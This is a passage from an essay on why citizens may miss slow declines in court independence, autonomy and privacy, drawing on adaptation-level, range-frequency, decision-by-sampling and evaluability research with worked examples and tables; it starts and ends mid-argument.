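With five readings this is 1.58 points a year, which is larger than the decline of 1 point a year. With ten it is 0.55, and twice that is 1.10, still larger than the decline. With eleven it is 0.48, and twice that is 0.95, so the decline exceeds it. By then ten years have passed since the first reading and the courts have lost 10 points. Errors in the readings would still hide the trend from the observer almost half the time. She needs 14 readings for a better than four-in-five chance of finding it.

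People who use the same readings less well take longer to detect the trend. Someone who compares each reading only with the previous one will see an apparent improvement in about 44% of years, even though the courts get worse every year. Someone who applies the same test to the difference between the first and latest readings has to wait 15 years instead of ten. The extra years are a human failure, or at least a failure of method, but the first ten are not. Seeing no trend after five years therefore does not show that a citizen is blind to slow change, but a citizen who still sees none in 30 years of readings has missed something she could have seen.

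The wait also depends on how the observer weighs missing a decline against raising a false alarm. If she thinks missing a decline is much worse, she could act when the slope exceeds one standard error. That would take seven readings, but she would wrongly report a decline about one time in six when nothing was changing. Steeper declines take fewer readings to detect. The share of Poles who rated their courts' independence as good fell by an average of 4.5 points a year between 2017 and 2023, and four readings would be enough to detect a decline at that rate with the same noise.

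More frequent readings would help too. With monthly readings and independent errors of the same size, the observer would need 56 readings, taken over 55 months instead of ten years. But readings taken close together often share the same errors. Corbett, Fischer and Whitney (2011), in *Facilitating Stable Representations*, asked people to estimate the number of dots in displays that reappeared after one or more others. Estimates made further apart in time were more independent, so combining them gave more information. Likewise, we may learn less from twelve monthly ratings by the same expert than from one rating each by twelve experts who have not spoken to each other.

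Citizens can sometimes do better than this ideal observer because they have more information than the index readings. If parliament passes a law that lets a minister dismiss judges at will, they don't need to wait for an eleventh reading to know that the courts have become less independent.

### A just-noticeable difference for autonomy

A quantity can have a threshold even if no sense organ detects it. García-Pérez and Alcalá-Quintana point out that no organ senses time, but people can still say which of two tones lasted longer. In 38 of the 45 sets of data they collected, a curve based on the logarithm of duration fitted people's answers better than one based on duration itself, as expected if Weber's and Fechner's laws apply. According to *Weber's Law as the emergent phenomenon of choices based on global inhibition*, Wilhelm Wundt, a founder of experimental psychology, thought that Weber's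 law described judgement rather than perception. If he was right, the law could in principle extend to things that people judge but cannot sense.

The greater difficulty is that autonomy, unlike time, has no unit. Saying that a person needs a 10% loss before she notices requires a scale with a true zero. Worsley and colleagues excluded hue and angle from their analysis because it is unclear whether those scales have one. A prisoner clearly has less autonomy than a free person, but nobody can say that she has 30% as much. Counting freedoms doesn't solve this, because losing the right to vote is a greater loss than losing the right to choose one's parking space.

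It may still be possible to measure a threshold for a change that has no unit, such as a decline in workers' control over their jobs. A researcher could collect accounts of working life at one company from different years, remove the dates, and ask readers which of two accounts describes workers with more say over their jobs. If the company's records independently showed that workers had been losing control, the researcher could find how many years apart the accounts must be for readers to choose correctly 75% of the time. That gap would be the just-noticeable difference. It would depend on the accounts as well as the readers, because the change would be harder to see if the accounts left out the right to refuse overtime, which workers later lost. It would also apply only to people who can compare both accounts, which the workers themselves could do only if someone had kept the old one.

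## Mathematical models of judgement by comparison

A worker who has kept the old account, and can see that she once had more say over her job, still has to judge whether her present job is a bad one. Psychologists have built mathematical models of such judgements, and in all of them a person compares the present level with others that she remembers or sees around her. She may use the average of those levels, the highest and lowest of them, or the number of them that are lower than the present one. Which of these she uses greatly affects how she judges a slow decline.

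### Helson's neutral point

The American psychologist Harry Helson published adaptation-level theory in 1947. The adaptation level is the stimulus value that currently seems neutral, so a weight above it feels heavy and a weight below it feels light. *Contextual effects in salary satisfaction* (Birnbaum and Rouvere, 2023) explains that Helson thought every relevant stimulus, past or present, contributes to this level. Some are the stimuli the person is judging. Others form the background. For example, a five-inch circle looks large on a six-inch square but smaller on a six-foot screen. The rest, which Helson called residual, come from earlier experience.

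Helson averaged sensations rather than physical amounts. If sensations follow Fechner's logarithm, the neutral point is a weighted geometric mean:

log(neutral point) = p × log(judged stimuli) + q × log + r × log(past experience)

The weights p, q and r add up to 1. Suppose someone is used to lifting about 100 grams and is judging a series of objects that also averages 100 grams, but lifts 400 grams before each judgement. If the 400 grams count for a quarter of the average, the neutral point rises from 100 to 141 grams. An object of 120 grams, which used to feel heavy, now feels light.

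People's past experience can differ a lot. Birnbaum and Rouvere describe a 1963 study in which children of about ten put middle age at 36, students put it at 41, and people in their seventies put it at 49. The researchers could fit these answers with Helson's theory by including each person's own age in the average.

Helson's theory implies that satisfaction and dissatisfaction balance over time, because distances above and below an average cancel out. A good experience raises the neutral point and makes later ones seem worse. A bad decade would likewise make the ordinary years after it seem good.

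### Range and rank

Allen Parducci proposed range-frequency theory in 1965 as an alternative to Helson's. Parducci, in *Contextual Skewing and Overall Mean Judgment*, writes it as

J = wR + (1 − w)F

where J is the judgement, from 0 (worst) to 1 (best). R is the position of the judged item between the lowest and highest levels in the comparison, (x − lowest) / (highest − lowest). F is its rank among all n levels, (rank − 1) / (n − 1), counting from the worst. The weight w is typically about 0.5.

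Parducci tested the theory by letting people win small sums of money and rate each win from 1 to 7. One group won between 1 and 21 cents, usually near the top of that range. Another won between 7 and 27 cents, usually near the bottom. Both groups won 14 cents on average, so by Helson's theory they should have been equally satisfied overall. But the first group's ratings averaged 4.5 and the second's 3.4. None of the 30 people in the second group averaged as high as 4.5.

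Range-frequency theory predicts this difference. Ranks always average 0.5, so only the range can move the overall average:

average judgement = 0.5 + w × (mean − midpoint) / range

The first group's mean of 14 was 3 cents above its midpoint, and the second group's mean was 3 cents below its midpoint. With w = 0.5, the predicted ratings are about 4.5 and 3.5.

Raising the best prizes can therefore make people less satisfied. Parducci calculated that if half of the first group's 21-cent prizes became 30-cent prizes, the group's average rating would fall to 4.0, because every other prize would be further from the top. In a declining society, the memory of one exceptionally good year would similarly lower a person's opinion of all other years for as long as she remembered it.

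In 2006 Neil Stewart, Nick Chater and Gordon Brown proposed decision by sampling, a model in which the value of an amount depends only on its rank among other amounts a person recalls. Stewart (2009), in *Decision by Sampling*, argues that people are good at saying which of two things is larger but bad at estimating the size of either. In the model, a person values a gain of £12 by recalling a few other amounts, say £1, £5, £33, £45 and £82. The £12 is larger than two of the five, so its value is 2/5.

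This procedure can produce a curve like Fechner's even when no sense organ is involved. Stewart used about 320,000 payments into British bank accounts as a rough guide to the gains that people remember. Small payments were much more common than large ones, so an increase from £10 to £110 passes many more remembered payments than an increase from £1,000 to £1,100. Stewart calculated that value should grow roughly as the 0.47 power of the amount. Experiments in which people judged the value of money had found powers between 0.43 and 0.54.

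Decision by sampling is also the easiest of the three models to apply to abstract social goods, because it needs no unit of measurement. Nobody can average ten years of autonomy, as Helson's theory requires, but a worker may well know she had more autonomy in one job than in another.

### The same memories in each model

Suppose a country's courts now score 60 on a 100-point index of independence, and a citizen remembers levels of 50, 55, 80 and 100 as well as the present 60. Some years later the courts still score 60, but she has forgotten the two best years and instead remembers two mediocre ones, at 62 and 65. The last column of the table shows what happens if she forgets the best years and nothing replaces them.

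| | Remembers 50, 55, 60, 80, 100 | Remembers 50, 55, 60, 62, 65 | Remembers 50, 55, 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helson's neutral point | 67 | 58 | 55 |
| Position of 60 in the range (R) | 0.20 | 0.67 | 1 |
| Rank of 60 (F), used in decision by sampling | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 |
| Range-frequency judgement, w = 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.58 | 1 |

With all the weight on these levels, Helson's neutral point falls from 67 to 58, so the courts go from 10% below neutral to 3% above it without changing. The range-frequency judgement also rises, from 0.35 to 0.58. The rank stays the same because two remembered years are still better than the present and two are still worse. Remembering good years as less good therefore doesn't affect rank as long as they still seem better than the present, but forgetting them does.

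Even the first kind of protection may fail if people remember some years more easily than others. Brown and Matthews (2011), in *Decision by sampling and memory distinctiveness*, propose that people are less likely to recall levels that closely resemble others. In the first column, 50 and 55 are close together, while 80 and 100 stand apart. If the citizen recalls the two low years half as often as the two high ones, 60 exceeds only a third of the years she recalls. In the second column, the similar years might be 62 and 65. If she recalls those half as often as the others, 60 exceeds two-thirds. Her opinion of the courts has risen from 0.33 to 0.67, although she still judges only by rank.

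### How large the gap feels during a slow decline

In the earlier example of slowly warming skin, the temperature never got more than a fixed distance ahead of the moving neutral point. Helson's idea leads to the same prediction about steady decline. Suppose that a person's standard closes a share a of the gap between itself and the actual level each year, and that the level then falls by s. Adaptation leaves (1 − a) of the old gap, and the new fall adds s:

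new gap = (1 − a) × old gap + s

The gap stops growing once the amount adaptation removes each year, a × gap, equals the amount the decline adds, s. The gap is then s/a.

If the courts lose 1 point a year and the standard people judge them by closes a quarter of the gap each year, the gap is 1 point in the first year, then 1.75, 2.31 and 2.73, and it approaches 4. After 50 years the courts have fallen from 100 to 50, but they still seem less than 4 points worse than normal.

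A sudden loss of 50 points would feel very different at first. The gap would start at 50, then shrink to 37.5, 28 and 21 as the standard adjusted. But the gaps in all the years until adaptation is complete add up to 50/a, or 200, for both the sudden loss and the slow one. In this model, a slow decline causes as much total discontent as a sudden one, but spreads it thinly over many years.

So only if people respond to how strong their discontent is at each moment can the model explain why they accept a slow decline. Suppose they protest when the gap exceeds 10 points. The sudden loss keeps the gap above 10 for six years, while the slow loss never raises it that high. A government could avoid protest forever by keeping the yearly loss below *a* times the threshold, or 2.5 points a year in this example.

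This result depends on several assumptions, including that older years keep losing influence. Closing a quarter of the gap each year amounts to averaging all past levels, with 25% of the weight on last year, 19% on the year before, 14% on the year before that, and so on. If the citizen gave equal weight to every year of her life, the gap would reach 25 points after 50 years and keep growing.

Another assumption is that people keep no fixed standard. The model would not fit Frederick and Loewenstein's Russian émigrés, who kept judging by what they had once owned. Even a weak memory of the original level changes the result. If that level kept a tenth of the weight in the citizen's standard, the gap would be 8.6 points after 50 years and would pass the protest threshold after 64 years.

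The calculation also assumes that a is constant, although people may adapt to losses and gains at different speeds, and it measures the gap in points. Helson's own average uses logarithms, so the relative size of the gap matters. If the level started at 100 and fell by 1 point a year, with a = 0.25, the standard would be about 4% above the actual level near the start and almost 20% above it by the time the level had fallen to 20. A steady loss in points would then feel worse as it went on, and only a loss of a constant percentage would keep the relative gap constant.

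Range-frequency theory and decision by sampling make almost the opposite prediction. If the courts get worse every year, the present is always the worst year the citizen has known. Its position in the range and its rank are both 0, so she should give the courts the lowest possible rating every year. The same is true if she remembers only the last five years, because the present is the worst of those too. Decision by sampling predicts the same rating whether the courts lose 1 point a year or 10.

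In practice, other memories and comparisons would soften this judgement. Older Hungarians can compare today's courts with those of the communist state before 1989, and others may think of countries with worse courts. Noise in the readings also softens it. Take the earlier example of courts that lose 1 point a year, with yearly readings that contain a random error of 5 points. A citizen who compares the latest reading with the previous five will find it better than about a third of them on average, and this share stays the same throughout the decline. If she compares it with the previous 20, the share drops to about an eighth. Under the rank model, a slow and noisy decline is therefore easier to tolerate than a fast one, but mainly for people with short memories.

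### Tests with weights and salaries

Researchers have tested these models mostly with collections of weights, dots or salaries, rather than with things that get steadily worse. The results are therefore much better evidence of which comparisons people make than of how their standard of comparison changes over the years.

Some of the evidence against Helson comes from experiments with lifted weights. In *Assimilation and contrast effects of anchoring stimuli on judgments*, Sherif, Taub and Hovland (1958) had six students rate weights of 55 to 141 grams on a scale from 1 to 6. In nine of the ten sessions, the students first lifted an anchor, a comparison weight that they were to call a 6. When the anchor was much heavier than the series, they rated the other weights as lighter. Helson's theory predicts this, because a heavy anchor raises the neutral point. But when the anchor weighed 141 grams,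 the same as the heaviest weight in the series, they rated the other weights as heavier. In a second experiment with a series that began at 75 grams, a 71-gram anchor shifted ratings down towards it, while anchors of 43 and 35 grams raised them.

None of the three models predicts the pull towards a nearby anchor. Adding a heavy weight to the comparison can raise the average, stretch the range or lower the rank of everything else, and each of these changes should make the other weights seem lighter. The pull resembles the bias towards the recent past in the experiments with ageing faces. If it also occurs with institutions, comparing this year's courts with last year's slightly better ones could make people think more highly of this year's, while comparing them with the courts of 20 years ago would make people think less of them. However, the students were told which number to give the anchor,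 and anyone who has to call a 347-gram weight a 6 has good reason to give 141 grams a lower number, no matter how heavy it feels.

Birnbaum and Rouvere used salaries to test the models against each other. They asked 325 people to imagine finding a list of what 22 equally qualified colleagues earned, and to rate how happy they would be with each salary. There were two versions of the list, both running from $40,000 to $52,000. A salary of $46,000 was the ninth-lowest in the first and the fourteenth-lowest in the second. The second list had a slightly higher average, so by Helson's theory $46,000 should have seemed no better there, and probably a little worse. But people were happier with it in the second list, as both range-frequency theory and decision by sampling predict.

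In a second experiment with 607 people, mostly students, the researchers kept the ranks fixed and changed the extremes. Everyone rated the same 13 salaries between $42,000 and $50,000, but the lowest salary on the list was either $26,000 or $40,000 and the highest was either $52,000 or $70,000. People were happiest with the 13 salaries when the list ran from $26,000 to $52,000, and least happy when it ran from $40,000 to $70,000. Decision by sampling in its original form predicts no difference. Of the six theories that Birnbaum and Rouvere compared, only range-frequency theory fitted both experiments.

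Brown and Matthews had already given a reason to doubt that such results refute the rank model. They simulated people who judged wages only by rank but were less likely to recall wages that closely resembled others. When they fitted range-frequency theory to the simulated answers, the fitted model put 95% of the weight on the range, which the simulated people had not used. Birnbaum and Rouvere reply that this version of the rank model does not specify what should happen when an experimenter moves the extremes. The dispute matters little for predicting salary ratings but more for autonomy, because people can rank things that have no unit, whereas judging a position in a range requires some sense of distance.

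The salary experiments also showed how little a new comparison can change people's existing standards. In the first experiment, 34 people gave every salary the lowest rating, and some of them commented that nobody could live on so little. Another 14 gave every salary the highest rating, and some of them found the same salaries unbelievably high. Among full-time workers, those earning more than $52,000 were less happy with the listed salaries than those earning less. Birnbaum and Rouvere used range-frequency theory to estimate the salaries each income group had in mind. The estimates ran from about $27,000 to $58,000 for people earning under $40,000, and from about $39,000 to $69,000 for those earning $85,000 or more. They warn against relying on these figures outside the range of salaries they tested.

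Studies of real incomes also suggest that people judge their pay by comparing it with other people's. Christopher Boyce, Gordon Brown and Simon Moore concluded in 2010 that life satisfaction depends on the rank of a person's income and not on the income itself. In 2012 David Card and colleagues reported that employees who learn what their co-workers earn can become dissatisfied if they earn less than the median. People who compare themselves only with others could miss a decline that affects everyone equally. If every employer in an industry takes away the same freedoms at the same speed, no worker's rank changes. To notice the loss, a worker would have to remember what work used to be like for her or know about a different industry.

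Position and rank do not explain everything people object to. In *Range-frequency models of within-subjects contextual effects*, Birnbaum and Rouvere (2025) showed the same people several lists of colleagues' salaries. An extended range-frequency model correctly predicted when people would be happier with a lower salary. But to describe the ratings well, Birnbaum and Rouvere also had to include how underpaid a person was compared with everyone else on the list. Some people in the 2023 experiments had already written that they would be unhappy in any workplace that paid equally deserving people unequally. A citizen may likewise object to a judge's dismissal because it is unjust, even if the courts as a whole are still better than the standard she compares them with.

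### Changed words or changed sensations

Nearly all this evidence consists of ratings, so it is open to Stevens's objection that only people's labels may have changed. The ten-year-olds who put middle age at 36 presumably saw the same faces as everyone else but drew the line in a different place. In an extreme example from Michael Birnbaum, one group rated how big the number 9 is, another group rated 221, and the 9 was rated bigger. Nobody who sees both numbers makes this mistake. The two groups seem to have judged their numbers against different numbers, so their ratings are not comparable.

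In vision, adaptation can change the experience itself. Webster, Werner and Field (2005), in *Adaptation and the Phenomenology of Perception*, imagine two people with identical eyes, one in a white room and one in a reddish room. Each person's colour vision adjusts to the average colour of the room, and in time both rooms look nearly colourless. If the two could then look through each other's eyes, what one saw as white would look red to the other. This adjustment is useful because light levels vary by a factor of about 300 within a scene but about 10<sup>14</sup> between scenes, and a single neuron can signal only a small number of levels. Lockhead, in *Context Defines Psychology*, mentions other effects of context that people see too immediately for adaptation to be the cause.

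Mellers and Birnbaum (1982), in *Loci of Contextual Effects in Judgment*, found a way to separate changes in how people describe a sensation from changes in the sensation itself. Students rated the darkness of squares filled with dots. Everyone saw the same six squares, with 12 to 90 dots. Some students also saw five squares with few dots, and others saw five with many. As range-frequency theory predicts, the ratings of the six shared squares depended on which other squares each student saw.

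The researchers then asked other students how different the squares in each pair were. If the extra squares had changed how dark the shared ones looked, they should also have changed which pairs looked most different, but they did not. The students apparently saw the same darkness in both conditions but rated it differently. Stevens, who had dismissed effects of context as "no better than a nuisance", had supposed much the same.

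Later work suggests that context can change perception itself, and not only the labels people use. *The effect of stimulus frequency and range on category differentiation* reports an experiment in which people judged how similar colours were, without naming or classifying them. The similarities they perceived changed when 90% of the colours came from one category. A related dispute concerns numerical estimates, which tend to move towards a number that people have just considered. Shane Frederick and Daniel Mochon proposed in 2012 that this first number changes how people use the scale without changing their impression of the object. In the experiments reported in *Anchoring without scale distortion*, people considered a first number, answered twelve questions about other values on the same scale, and then made their estimate. The first number still influenced the estimate, while the most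 recent one had little effect, which is hard to explain by a change in how people used the scale.

People may be less open to such influences when they have an outside standard. *Why Context Influences Preferences Elicited with Willingness to Pay Less* suggests that people asked to name a price for something think of what similar goods cost, so the other options in front of them influence them less. Courts have no market price. The closest equivalents are published indices and other countries' laws, but citizens have to look for them.

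Mellers and Birnbaum's last experiment complicates Stevens's objection. They asked students to compare the darkness of a square with the size of a circle. This time the other squares did change the values the students seemed to give to darkness. Darkness and size have no common unit, so the students probably judged how dark the square was compared with the other squares and how large the circle was compared with the other circles, then compared the two positions. A voter weighing courts against wages has a similar problem. Courts at 60 are near the bottom of the range for someone who remembers them at 100, and near the top for someone whose best memory is 65. Even if both voters would describe the courts the same way, the second has less reason to give up a wage rise for them.

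## Experiments on qualities that are hard to judge alone

A voter may care about the courts and still give them little weight against a wage rise, because she knows what the rise is worth to her but not whether a score of 60 for the courts is good. Psychologists call a quality evaluable if people can tell how good or bad a given level is without comparing it with something else. Christopher Hsee of the University of Chicago has studied what happens when people can't tell.

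### Two dictionaries

Hsee (1996), in *The Evaluability Hypothesis*, asked 116 students to imagine that they were shopping for a second-hand music dictionary and planned to spend between $10 and $50. One dictionary had 10,000 entries and looked like new. The other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. Some students saw only one of them and others saw both. According to Read the Sequences' *Evaluability (and Cheap Holiday Shopping)*, students who saw only one dictionary offered an average of $24 for the smaller one and $20 for the larger, while those who saw both offered an average of $19 for the smaller and $27 for the larger.

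Hsee's explanation is that a student who sees only one dictionary has no idea whether 10,000 entries is a lot, but knows that a torn cover is bad, so she bases her judgment on the cover. If she sees both dictionaries, she learns that one has twice as many entries as the other, and this matters more to her than the cover. She learns little new about the cover from the comparison.

The gap between $24 and $20 is weak evidence by itself, because chance would produce one that large about one time in ten. The evidence that the order changed between the two conditions is much stronger. *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options* (Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues, 1999) gives the prices from two more of Hsee's experiments, in which students hired a programmer or bought a CD player.

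| What people priced | Average price when seen alone | Average price when seen together |
|---|---|---|
| Dictionary, 10,000 entries, like new | $24 | $19 |
| Dictionary, 20,000 entries, torn cover | $20 | $27 |
| Programmer, 10 programs written, grade average 4.9 out of 5 | $32,700 | $31,200 |
| Programmer, 70 programs written, grade average 3.0 out of 5 | $26,800 | $33,200 |
| CD player, 5 discs, 0.003% distortion | $212 | $228 |
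| CD player, 20 discs, 0.01% distortion | $256 | $204 |
| The 5-disc player, with the usual range of distortion | $222 | $222 |
| The 20-disc player, with the usual range of distortion | $177 | $186 |

The CD players are the best test of the explanation. Everyone knew that less distortion means better sound, but few knew whether 0.01% was a lot. Hsee told some of the students that most players on the market ranged from 0.002% (best) to 0.012% (worst). Those who saw only the 20-disc player could then tell that it sounded bad without seeing a second one. They offered $177 instead of $256, and the reversal disappeared.

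People can even prefer less of something good. Hsee (1998) found that people judged a set of 24 intact pieces of dinnerware more favourably than a set containing the same 24, seven more intact pieces and a few broken ones. People who saw both sets preferred the larger one. In a related experiment, a $45 scarf seemed a more generous gift than a $55 coat. The Many Labs 2 project repeated the scarf experiment with thousands of people in 2018 and found the same preference.

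Reversals of this kind are common in consumer research, according to *Preference reversals in ethicality judgments of medical treatments*. In *How does preference reversal appear and disappear?*, people preferred riskier gambles when they judged each one separately and safer gambles when they judged them together. *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations With Multiple Alternatives* (2017) reports that adding a third option changed the reversal. Someone who compares her country with two others may therefore judge it differently from someone who compares it with one.

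### One society at a time

In *General Evaluability Theory* (2010), Hsee and Jiao Zhang asked more broadly when people respond to how much they have of something they care about. They proposed that any one of three things can make people sensitive to the level of a quality: judging several options together, knowing how the quality is distributed, or having an inborn scale for it. For example, a person shivering in a cold room can tell she is uncomfortable without comparing it with another room or knowing how room temperatures vary.

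Citizens live in one society at a time, which makes it hard to judge several together. But they can remember earlier years, and Hsee and colleagues treat separate and joint judgement as the two ends of a continuum. A house hunter who sees houses one by one still compares each with those she remembers. Yet preferences also reverse between people who see two options side by side and people who see the same two one after the other. So people who have lived under both the old courts and the new ones are not in the same position as people who see them together. In a slow decline, the most recent year is the easiest to remember and differs least from the present.

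Some people have better points of comparison than others. A judge who has worked in two countries can compare their courts, but someone who has carried a phone since childhood may never have known a time when nobody recorded where she went.

People who judge an option alone rely on qualities that are easy to evaluate, often those with only two possible values. Hsee and colleagues describe a study by Lowenthal in which people judged two candidates for Congress. One would bring 5,000 jobs but had a misdemeanour conviction, and the other would bring 1,000 jobs and had a clean record. People voted for the first when they saw both, but rated the second more highly when they judged each alone.

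A country's courts have both kinds of quality. Some are yes-or-no matters, such as whether the constitution still guarantees the courts' independence or whether the government has dismissed a particular judge. The number of judges who feel free to rule against the government is a matter of degree, like the number of entries in a dictionary. If citizens judge their courts without a comparison, one public dismissal could therefore provoke more anger than a larger loss of independence spread across hundreds of judges.

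### Scores without a scale

People can judge an option alone if they know what levels are usual or possible. Hsee and colleagues tested this with 294 students, who rated on a scale from 0 to 10 a foreign applicant's potential to succeed at university. Each student saw only one score for the applicant, from an unfamiliar exam. Some knew nothing else about the exam, some knew the average was 1,250, and some knew scores ran from 1,100 to 1,400.

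| What the students knew | Score 1,100 | Score 1,200 | Score 1,300 | Score 1,400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only that higher is better | 5.13 | 5.20 | 5.54 | 5.84 |
| The average score | 4.56 | 4.71 | 6.40 | 6.84 |
| The lowest and highest scores | 3.04 | 3.98 | 6.52 | 8.30 |

Without further information, students rated the best possible score less than a point above the worst. When they knew the range of possible scores, they rated it more than five points above. Knowing the average mainly helped them distinguish between scores on opposite sides of it. They rated 1,300 higher than 1,200 by 1.69 points, but 1,400 higher than 1,300 by only 0.44.

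If people judge their courts only by whether they are above the European average, a fall from far above it to just above it would hardly change their opinion, but another fall of the same size would change it sharply. But each student saw only one score, so the experiment can't show how people react when a score they already know begins to fall.

Citizens seldom have this kind of knowledge about abstract social goods. An employee may know the usual salary in her field but not how much say people in similar jobs have over their work. Suppose a phone user learns that 40 companies hold her location history. She understands the number, but she may not know whether to worry unless she knows whether other people's figure is 4 or 400. Specialists are better informed. A constitutional lawyer, for example, may know how a dozen countries appoint judges. Specialists could therefore be alarmed by a change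 that leaves the public indifferent, even if both groups care equally about fair courts.

### Warm rooms and jewellery

People with an inborn scale for a quality could judge it without such knowledge. *Hedonomics* (Tu and Hsee, 2018) describes a 2009 survey in which Hsee, Yang, Li and Shen looked for such a scale among people in 31 Chinese cities. Interviewers telephoned residents in winter and asked how warm their room was, how much their jewellery was worth, and how happy they were with each. In most cities, people with warmer rooms were happier with the temperature, and people with more valuable jewellery were happier with their jewellery.

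The results differed when the researchers compared whole cities. Chicago Booth's *Looking for a Deal on Happiness?* reports that rooms averaged 18.6 °C in Beijing and 15 °C in Nanjing, and that residents rated their happiness with the temperature at 5.18 in Beijing and 4.6 in Nanjing. Jewellery was worth an average of 9,700 yuan in Shanghai and 4,300 yuan in Wuhan, yet residents were almost equally happy with it (4.74 and 4.65). People seemed to feel warmth in absolute terms but to judge jewellery against what others in their city owned.

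Tu and Hsee attribute this to when a preference formed in human evolution. They count warmth, sleep, high-calorie food and social acceptance as inborn preferences, and diamonds and designer bags as learned ones. They also treat the wish for a warm room in winter as more inborn than the wish to earn $100,000 rather than $80,000. On this account, improving something people want by nature should please everyone even if everyone gets it, while improving something they have learned to want should please them mainly if others don't have it.

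The survey is weaker evidence about jewellery than about temperature. Beijing and Nanjing differ in more than heating, but if people had rated their rooms only against their neighbours' rooms, average ratings should not have risen with temperature across 31 cities. Stevens's objection could explain the flat result for jewellery, because Shanghai's residents may enjoy their jewellery more than Wuhan's do but use the rating scale differently.

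Tu and Hsee also report that happiness lasts longer when a purchase satisfies an inborn preference. Participants first learned how inborn preferences differ from other preferences. They then recalled a purchase that satisfied one kind and rated how happy it made them at the time and how happy it made them now. Because they knew which kind they were rating, they may have given the answers they thought fit that kind.

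### Is there an inborn scale for autonomy?

If people feel autonomy as they feel warmth, losing it would hurt even if the loss were slow and affected everyone. The best argument that they do comes from self-determination theory, developed by the psychologists Edward Deci and Richard Ryan. They hold that people in every culture need autonomy, competence and close relationships. They define autonomy as acting willingly, for reasons one endorses, and not simply as being independent of other people.

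In 2015 Beiwen Chen and colleagues studied autonomy and well-being among about 1,050 young people in Belgium, China, Peru and the United States. In all four countries, those whose need for autonomy was better satisfied reported greater well-being. The link was no weaker among people who expressed less desire for autonomy. This result is hard to explain if autonomy matters only to people who have learned to value it.

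But an inborn need doesn't guarantee an inborn sense of whether it is met. People need oxygen, yet the urge to breathe comes mostly from carbon dioxide building up in the blood, so a pilot in thin air can pass out without feeling short of breath. People may similarly feel some losses of autonomy and not others. An employee notices the pressure when her manager orders her to do something. If the manager instead removes the best options before she chooses, she may pick willingly from the rest and feel as autonomous as before. Chen's study can't rule this out, because it measured how autonomous people felt, not how much control they had. Happier people may also describe everything in their lives more favourably.

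The Chinese survey suggests a better test. Researchers could record which decisions employees at many firms are allowed to make, then ask how satisfied they are with their freedom at work. If autonomy is like warmth, average satisfaction should be higher at the freer firms. If it is more like jewellery, employees should be more satisfied only when they have more freedom than their colleagues. In *The AB Identification Survey*, Yang, Hsee and Zheng (2012) present a simpler questionnaire for the same purpose, which they checked against experiments.

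The case for an inborn scale is weaker for the other two goods, privacy and judicial independence. Many people dislike a stranger staring at them through a window, without any comparison, so there may be an inborn scale for being watched. But a person can't feel a company storing a record of her movements. Courts are too recent for humans to have evolved a sense of judicial independence, though people do seem to judge unfair treatment easily. In a study by Bazerman, Loewenstein and White that Hsee and colleagues discuss, people considered ways to settle a dispute with a neighbour. When they saw two settlements together, 75% preferred $600 for themselves and $800 for the neighbour over $500 each. When they rated the settlements one at a time, 71% found the equal split more acceptable.

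This sense of fairness may protect courts less than one would hope. Someone who loses an unfair case may feel wronged without knowing anything about other courts. But if a government interferes only in cases that matter to it and leaves divorces and traffic disputes to honest judges, most people who go to court will have nothing to object to.

### What a comparison would change

The theory predicts that citizens will give more weight to their courts if they can compare them with the courts of ten years ago or of another country. If this prediction holds, their earlier indifference did not come from a lack of concern. *How the evaluability bias shapes transformative decisions* (2024) makes this point about personal choices, where people may give little weight to a value they care about very much if they find it hard to assess.

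The exam experiment suggests that a published index would help less if it gave only this year's score. Adding the range of scores should help, but the choice of range matters, as in Parducci's theory. A ten-point fall could alarm people if the scale runs from the worst to the best courts in the European Union, but look minor if the scale includes dictatorships.

Showing several years at once may work better still, because people find it easy to judge whether something is getting better or worse. Hsee and colleagues report that people who saw only one four-year salary plan liked it more if the salary rose than if it fell, although the falling plan paid more. People who saw both plans slightly preferred the one that paid more. A graph of falling scores could therefore worry someone who doesn't know what a good score is.

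Comparisons should have little effect where people already have a scale of their own. Hsee and colleagues cite Beattie and Baron's finding that changing the range affected judgements only of unfamiliar things. This gives another way to test whether autonomy has an inborn scale. If employees' satisfaction with their freedom changes a lot after they learn how much others have, they probably depended on comparison, but if it stays the same, they probably had a scale already.

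A comparison can also mislead. Marginal Revolution's *On Preferring A to B, while also preferring B to A* (2018) describes the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's warning that the difference people notice side by side may not be the one that matters. A dictionary with 20,000 entries may even be worse for everyday use than a shorter one, because it takes longer to find a word. Tu and Hsee similarly argue that shoppers who compare televisions in a store may pay extra for a bigger screen, then find at home, with only one set, that the size adds little to their enjoyment. Citizens who see their courts ranked just below a neighbour's might likewise resent a difference that affects hardly anyone.

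Making one quality easier to judge can also draw attention away from another. In a further experiment by Hsee, students priced television sets that had one score for picture clarity and another for warranty. When both scores were numbers without units, students tended to offer more for the set with the clearer picture, even if they saw only one set. Once they learned that the warranty score was a number of months, those who saw only one set tended to offer more for the set with the longer warranty. If this carries over to politics, a government that publishes clear wage figures every month could make voters care less about the courts without hiding anything about the courts.

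## Experiments in which standards and categories drift

A person may not know whether a score of 60 for the courts is good but still recognise interference, such as a minister telephoning a judge about a pending case. If she counts such acts over the years, she can notice a decline in the courts without an index. But her counts are comparable only if her idea of interference stays the same. In experiments on colours, faces and research ethics, people's ideas of what belonged in a category changed with how often they saw clear examples of it.

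### Rare problems and wider categories

In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (2018), Levari, Gilbert and colleagues showed 21 Harvard students 1,000 dots, one at a time, in colours from very purple to very blue, and asked whether each dot was blue. For one group, half the dots always came from the blue half of the range. For the other, this share fell after 200 dots to 40%, then 28%, 16% and finally 6%. The first group judged colours the same way at the end as at the start, but the second began to call shades blue that they had earlier called not blue.

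This is called prevalence-induced concept change. A category widens when clear examples of it become rare, and narrows when they become common. Six more experiments tested how far the effect extends.

| Study | People | What they judged | What the researchers changed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21 | Dots | Blue dots fell from 50% to 6% | "Blue" widened |
| 2 | 39 | Dots | Students knew in advance that blue dots would become rarer | "Blue" widened |
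| 3 | 91 | Dots | Some students had instructions to stay consistent, and some of these could also win money | "Blue" widened in all groups with fewer blue dots |
| 4 | 37 | Dots | Blue dots became rare gradually for some students and suddenly for others | "Blue" widened about equally |
| 5 | 22 | Dots | Blue dots rose from 6% to 50% | "Blue" narrowed |
| 6 | 48 | Computer-generated faces | Threatening faces fell from 50% to 6% | "Threat" widened |
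| 7 | 84 | Research proposals | Unethical proposals fell from 33% to 4% | "Unethical" widened |

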